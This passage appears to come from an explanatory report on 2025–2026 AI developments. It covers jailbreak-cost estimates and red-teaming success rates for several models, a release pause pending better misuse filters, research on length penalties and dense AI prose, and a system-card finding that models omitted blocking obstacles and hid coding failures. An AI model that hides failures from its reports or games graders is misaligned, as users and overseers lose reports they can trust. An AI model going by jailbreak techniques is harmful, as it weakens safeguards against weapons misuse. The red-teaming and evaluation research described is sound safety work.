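$N_{\mathrm{ind}}$ is $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ calculated with all overlaps between different jailbreaks set to zero. Suppose ten jailbreaks are equally likely to pass. If they share no techniques, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 10. If each pair shares half its techniques, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is $100/(10+90\times 0.5)$, or about 1.8, and the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high.

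By this measure, finding a universal jailbreak in the four domains other than biology cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In cybersecurity, the estimate for Grok 4.5 was $206, more than eight times the $24 average. The dollar amounts therefore depend heavily on the method, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

The figure of more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, then fewer than 0.3% of such attacks work, with 95% confidence. An attacker would therefore need more than 330 attempts on average, and a similar calculation in dollars gives the lower bound. The true cost could be far higher, or the search might never succeed.

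These costs cover queries but not labour, and apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The team tested only fixed attacks. It excluded methods that adapt to a model's responses, which cost more but can be especially effective against the best-protected models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show that cheap, common attacks failed, but AISI's earlier experience suggests that determined experts can eventually find an attack that works.

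The tests also covered only ordinary chat, not agents, and the graders checked answers for relevance and detail but not accuracy. Timm and colleagues argue that checking accuracy would not change the ranking, citing Zhu and colleagues' finding that the most capable models lose little ability when jailbroken.

### A model that refused every direct request

The leaderboard covers only models that a company runs on its own servers. In *Security Stress Test*, published on 11 May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) separately tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct harmful request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Each of three simple jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

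Someone had already shared one of the jailbreaks on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it still worked without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Struppek and colleagues accessed the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still add filters.

These success rates cannot be compared with the leaderboard's, because the requests and attacks were different. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have had a perfect score in a test without jailbreaks.

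FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the leaderboard's test requests. It also used open models to rate the requests for technical soundness and harmfulness, because proprietary models often refused to do so. Safeguards can hinder the people who test them without stopping an attacker, who can use another model.

### Fifty attempts

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, measures the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards. The table shows results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for three models the company tested in November, along with the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed if the attempts were independent.

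| Model | Chemical weapons: one attempt | Chemical weapons: 50 attempts | Biological weapons: one attempt | Biological weapons: 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

If $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

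$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, this is $1 - 0.986^{50}$, or about 51%.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Some requests and techniques are much more promising than others, so successes cluster. Suppose that 14% of attackers use an approach that works one time in ten, and the rest use one that never works. The average success rate per attempt is still 1.4%, but after 50 attempts each, only about 14% of the attackers will have succeeded.

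Gray Swan's competition figures show strong signs of such clustering. Its red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who made 165 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many of the others may have tried only a few times, but differences in skill and technique probably explain much of the gap.

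Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each refusal can improve the next attempt, and one who finds a reliable technique can reuse or share it. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 51%. The estimate is more useful as evidence that a low failure rate alone does not protect against persistent attackers than as a forecast of how many will succeed.

Getting one answer is also much easier than getting a set of them. At 1.4% per attempt, someone who needed ten answers and had no reusable technique would make about 700 attempts on average, giving the provider many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work. Gray Swan's rates and FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks therefore measure different risks, and a model can have a few isolated failures without having a universal jailbreak.

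Neither measure counts refusals of harmless requests. The newer *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) combines the rate at which models refuse harmful requests with the rate at which they answer harmless ones about the same kinds of harm, and gives more weight to the refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids disputes over what a model should refuse. It also tests open-weight models without outside filters, as an attacker could run them.

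### Holding back new models

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Amodei called the current period the most treacherous in AI's development.

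Before Anthropic's pause, its model had withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July test. The test used only common attacks that take few resources, and Anthropic had said in June that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It had accepted a large number of false alarms in order to release Fable 5, but was now prepared to delay a release instead.

Suspending a model does not limit access to Grok 4.5 or the copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro already in circulation, and an attacker who needs only what those models can do has no reason to jailbreak a better-protected one. The suspension matters for abilities that no available model yet has. A jailbreak that unlocked those abilities would have the largest capability gain on Anthropic's scale.

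## Shorter answers by default, and what was lost with the length (2025–2026)

Overlong answers waste users' time and providers' computing power, and in 2025 AI companies began to control length directly. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a verbosity setting that software developers can set to low, medium or high. The setting changes the usual length of an answer, but an explicit request in the prompt, such as for a five-paragraph essay, overrides it. Developers can therefore choose short answers for a phone app and long ones for a research tool. Ordinary ChatGPT users don't choose a level, so the default length matters more to them.

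### New defaults

In May 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), promised the same information with less of "the verbosity and overformatting that can make responses too long". Press coverage reported that answers used about 30% fewer words and attributed the figure to OpenAI.

OpenAI also reported that the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor in internal tests on subjects such as medicine and law. Shorter answers contain fewer claims to get wrong, so brevity could explain part of this. If OpenAI counted false claims per answer, and the number of claims fell by 30% along with the words, each claim was still about a third less likely to be false (0.475/0.7 ≈ 0.68). Shortening the answers doesn't seem to have made them less accurate in those tests, though the two models also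 differ in other ways.

One example in the launch post shows a fault that word counts don't measure. A user asks whether some incorrect algebra looks right. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both begin by saying that it is correct, then notice further down that the user's solution fails when they check it. GPT-5.3 Instant never finds the mistake in the algebra and wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution. GPT-5.5 Instant finds the mistake and solves the equation, so OpenAI calls its answer stronger. But someone who reads only the first line of either answer is told that the algebra is correct. An answer that opened with the right verdict would have been shorter and better.

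GPT-6.2 followed in November. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guide describes the model as more concise by default and suggests that developers revisit prompts telling it to be concise. Such prompts, if written for a wordier model, could now make answers too short. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, letting customers do more within their usage limits. Output tokens normally include a model's reasoning, so the saving may not come from the text people read.

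The same ambiguity affects a figure of 40% for GPT-6.2. ctsd's *GPT-6.2* (2026), a German consultancy's blog post, says the new models' answers are about 40% shorter than their predecessors' and credits Artificial Analysis, without a link. Artificial Analysis measures conciseness by the number of tokens a model generates across its whole benchmark. The earlier GPT-6 Astra generated 54.3 million, against a median of 65.4 million for comparable models. If the 40% refers to a total of this kind, most of the drop could be in the reasoning, so it isn't safe to read the figure as a measurement of shorter answers.

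### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Training a model to write shorter answers can change more than their length. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a May 2026 paper whose authors include Fein, tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. The researchers trained it with GRPO against a learned reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. The table compares the runs with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$) to those with the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$).

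| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Chance of more confidence in a right answer than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

In the last row, a model whose confidence was unrelated to whether its answers were correct would score 50%. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. With the penalty, accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have considered the penalty a success.

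The rise in confidence is the easier part to explain. Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models give lower scores to answers that admit doubt, and the length penalty adds a second reason to leave the admission out, because it takes up tokens. At $\lambda = 8$, the penalty subtracts 0.08 points per token. With the KL weight of 0.02 used in these runs, the optimal policy would favor the shorter of two otherwise equal answers by a factor of about 55 per token saved ($e^{0.08/0.02} = e^4$). That is a strong incentive, though training stopped well short of the optimum, since answers lost only 34 tokens on average.

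The fall in accuracy probably has another cause. A small model may partly work out an answer by writing about it, and it loses that chance if it commits to an answer early. This would explain why multiple-choice scores held up, since those questions require only a letter. The experiment did not test this idea, and it used only one small model and one reward model. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers became shorter and more accurate at the same time, so shortening answers risks reducing accuracy but does not always do so.

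Shorter answers can also be more flattering. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users had judged that they had. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post, plausibly because polite disagreement takes more words than agreement. A penalty on length could therefore favour agreement, although in the training experiment the model did not give way to users significantly more or less often.

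### Why the usual tests miss the problem

Researchers normally check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, a check the paper calls an audit. Training then rewards different answers, which the policy itself writes. The paper's main theorem is that such an audit cannot establish whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere.

A simple correction works as follows. Let $\phi_i$ be the amount of some feature in an answer, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user. A linear regression on the audit answers gives each feature a weight $g_i$ in the reward model's score. If feature 1 is length, the correction subtracts its contribution:

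$$r = \sum_i g_i\phi_i + r_{\perp}, \qquad r' = r - g_1\phi_1$$

Here $r_{\perp}$ is the part of the score that the regression does not explain. Rerunning the regression on the same answers after the correction gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves every other weight unchanged. This result is guaranteed because the researchers calculated the correction from those same answers.

What happens in training also depends on the starting model. Training reweights the answers that this model would already write, so it matters which features go together in them. The proof uses a case in which the features follow bell curves. If $c$ is the covariance of length and confidence in those answers, removing the length term changes the trained policy's average confidence by

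$$\Delta = -\frac{g_1\,c}{\beta}$$

Suppose $g_1 = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.04$, and both features have a standard deviation of 1. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.3, the correction raises average confidence by 0.75 standard deviations. With no correlation, confidence stays the same, and with a correlation of +0.3, it falls by 0.75. The audit's result is the same in all three cases because its answers didn't come from the starting model.

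The paper sorts the possible outcomes by what happens to the answers' true quality and to the biases the correction did not target.

| True quality | Other biases stay put | Another bias moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

For the proof, the researchers constructed four starting models that share the same reward model, correction and audit answers. Training leads one to success, one to success with a side effect, one to substitution and one to overcorrection. Knowing the true quality of every audit answer would not help tell the four cases apart, because that is also the same in all of them.

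Corrections generally change the scale of the reward model's scores, and audits that only check which of two answers scores higher can also miss a large effect on training. Doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged but increases the reward model's influence on the policy as much as halving the KL penalty would. With $\beta = 0.04$, doubling a length bonus from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the factor by which training favors the longer answer from about 12 to about 148.

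The theorem does not cover every kind of test. An audit could use the starting model's own answers, though standard benchmarks for reward models don't. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena score a finished model's answers, so they can detect a fall in quality. But they don't measure confidence or flattery, so they can't show whether a successful fix also changed either one.

### What better tests would involve

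A second theorem says what would be enough to tell the outcomes apart. Researchers would need to measure true quality and every other relevant bias in the answers that policies write before and after the correction. This is nearly true by definition, since the paper defines the outcomes by those quantities, and nobody has a perfect measure of true quality. The practical advice that follows from it is more useful:

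- Use the corrected reward model to train a policy briefly, or to pick the best of several answers, and see whether the answers improve.
- Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers.
- Report how much the correction changed the scale of the scores.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models of different origins.

The paper acknowledges that even a clean result covers only the biases on the list. A bias that nobody thought to measure could still have grown.

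The researchers applied part of this advice to two published corrections for length. Fein and colleagues had already criticised the first, by Huang and co-authors, for leaving a correlation between length and score within each prompt. In the new tests, that correlation turned negative on AlpacaEval's instructions for all four recent reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than it had been before the correction. When the researchers used the corrected models to choose answers, length-controlled win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 3.6 points for one model. The second correction, Fein and colleagues' own, again helped four of the five reward models.

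The paper also reviewed 30 published corrections for reward-model biases. Five of them, including those of Singhal et al., Park et al. and Fein et al., made answers worse in at least one setting. Twelve others improved a policy's answers, but their developers did not report the effect on other biases. The remaining 13 were published without any measurement of their effect on a policy's answers. None of the 30 papers tracked confidence in those answers, although a length penalty is especially likely to affect it.

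The twelve corrections, out of 30, that led to better answers may well be successes, possibly with side effects that the improvement outweighed. The review gives more reason to doubt claims that a correction removed length bias and changed nothing else. It covers only published methods, so it doesn't show how carefully OpenAI or Anthropic checks for side effects when shortening a product's answers.

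### Sentences that are harder to read

An answer can also become shorter because each sentence packs in more. By 2026, many people felt that AI-generated text had become harder to understand. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for grammatical causes, choosing features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading.

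| Feature | Example from a model | Why it can be hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, with no word to announce the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers expect a person or an animal |
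| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Related words far apart | "guitar" and "teaches", with eight words between them | The reader has to remember the first word |
| Rare combination of words | "verified red" | Unexpected words take longer to read |

Most of these constructions also save words. For example, "bites" is shorter than "causes a problem". People use all of them, and a single one is no trouble. The question was whether models use them too often.

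Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, including four Claude models and three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The models held conversations of up to 12 turns on everyday topics, fixed bugs in five software projects while discussing the work with a simulated user, and wrote 980 school essays. The researchers compared this text with film subtitles, Stack Exchange posts and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students.

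In essays, all nine leading models used verbs for living things with lifeless subjects more often than students did, and all used more rare word combinations. The study had no human figures for these two features in conversation or coding. In conversation, most models also had longer gaps between related words, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than film subtitles, which are a loose match for a chat about whether to rent or buy a home. The essay comparison is fairer because the students and the models wrote on the same assignments.

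A second comparison doesn't need matching human text. The researchers had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer, the model could have said the same thing without it. After translation, text from the leading models had fewer rare word combinations, fewer nouns used as verbs and fewer inanimate subjects with verbs normally used for living things. Relative clauses without "that" also became rarer and those with "that" more common, so the models had evidently been leaving out the optional word.

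Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so some of this would happen to any text. But text from older Llama models changed little, which suggests that the method did not produce the whole effect. Among the three versions of Olmo, an open model, the effects were small in the one with only basic training, larger in the one tuned to follow instructions and largest in the one trained to reason. This points to something in the later training, but three versions of a single model are not enough to identify which part is responsible.

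Clark and colleagues did not test the text on readers. They found that models overuse constructions that slowed readers in other studies, and linking this to the complaints about AI prose is a reasonable inference. But a reader may cope easily with a missing "that" and still get lost because an answer assumes too much knowledge, and none of these measures would detect that problem.

### A possible cause

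Clark and colleagues suspect that the density comes from training on tasks such as maths and coding, where a program checks the result and no person has to understand the text. They point out that training on human preferences is a less likely cause, since it tends to lengthen answers. To see whether a length penalty could affect grammar, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. A program checked each sentence, and the model lost $\lambda$ points for every token.

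The training examples allowed two correct versions of each sentence, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong", and in most cases one was a token shorter. Only the penalty favoured the shorter version. For the best possible policy, each token saved multiplies the odds of the shorter version by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.04$, that is about 1.3 for the smallest penalty in the study, $\lambda = 0.01$, and about 12 for the largest, $\lambda = 0.1$.

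The results followed this pattern, and the model preferred the short version more strongly as the length penalty grew. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model omit "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people tend to include the word when what follows is hard to predict. The model also came to omit "that" in phrases that this training had not included, such as "sure that" and "so that". But of the four unrelated constructions that the researchers tested, only one shifted (from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof"), and only without the KL penalty.

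So a length penalty can change a model's grammar without anyone intending it. But the experiment does not explain phrases such as "verified red", because its test sentences did not include stacked nouns or nouns used as verbs, and the developers of the leading models have not said whether they penalise length in this way.

### Obstacles missing from GPT-6.2's reports

A short report is worse than a long one if it leaves out bad news. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, under the heading "Blocker Deception", that in two of OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that the new models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra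 on most alignment tests.

*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a more alarming figure from the technology site The New Stack, which reported that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. That could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, and the second would matter far more to someone relying on the model's work. Owen advises users to run the tests themselves and read the changes before accepting them, which is sensible in either case.

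The new default of concise answers may have caused the omissions, but the evidence shows only how often they occur. Another possibility is that training rewarded reports that made the work look finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that differs from what the user wanted. The improvement in Codex fits both explanations, since an instruction to report obstacles would reduce omissions in either case. Running the same tasks at several verbosity levels would help to distinguish them. If omissions were just as common in long reports, brevity could hardly be the main cause.

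### Fewer words, but not always less effort

Shorter text can be harder to read per word and still take less time overall. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 articles by people with versions rewritten by language models, using reading times predicted by a model trained on records of people's eye movements. The rewrites were shorter and had slightly lower total reading times, but each word took longer on average. This increase tended to be larger the more a model had shortened an article.

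The average reading time per word can rise without any word becoming harder to read. Suppose a text has 60 words that take 250 milliseconds each and 40 short function words that take 150. Reading it takes 21 seconds, or 210 milliseconds per word. Removing 20 of the function words cuts the total to 18 seconds but raises the average to 225 milliseconds, even if each remaining word takes as long as before. The total is therefore the better measure of a reader's effort, and by that measure the rewrites were slightly better. But neither figure reflects whether the reader understood the text or had to ask a follow-up question that a longer answer would have made unnecessary.

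Reactions to GPT-6.2 suggest that understanding the answers has become the larger problem for some users. Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that early testers complained of confusing responses and of tasks that the models ended too soon, while OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. 新浪科技's *GPT-6.2 官方使用指南来了！8 段提示词，建议抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's own guides to the models include prompts to fix replies that are hard to understand. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the models "very token-efficient" but said that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with" (quoted in Mowshowitz). Clark and colleagues gathered their text before GPT-6.2 came out, so it isn't known whether the constructions they measured caused these complaints.

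Verbosity has decreased but remains a problem. OpenAI has made its default answers shorter, and the complaint about padding applies less to them than to ChatGPT's answers in 2022. However, most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and a lower word count doesn't show that the words cut were unnecessary. In some models, dense prose has replaced part of the padding, which leaves more for the reader to work out.

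It seems that models can improve without writing more densely. Clark and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, on seven measures in each of their three settings. The newer model used fewer of the difficult constructions in 19 of the 21 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them.
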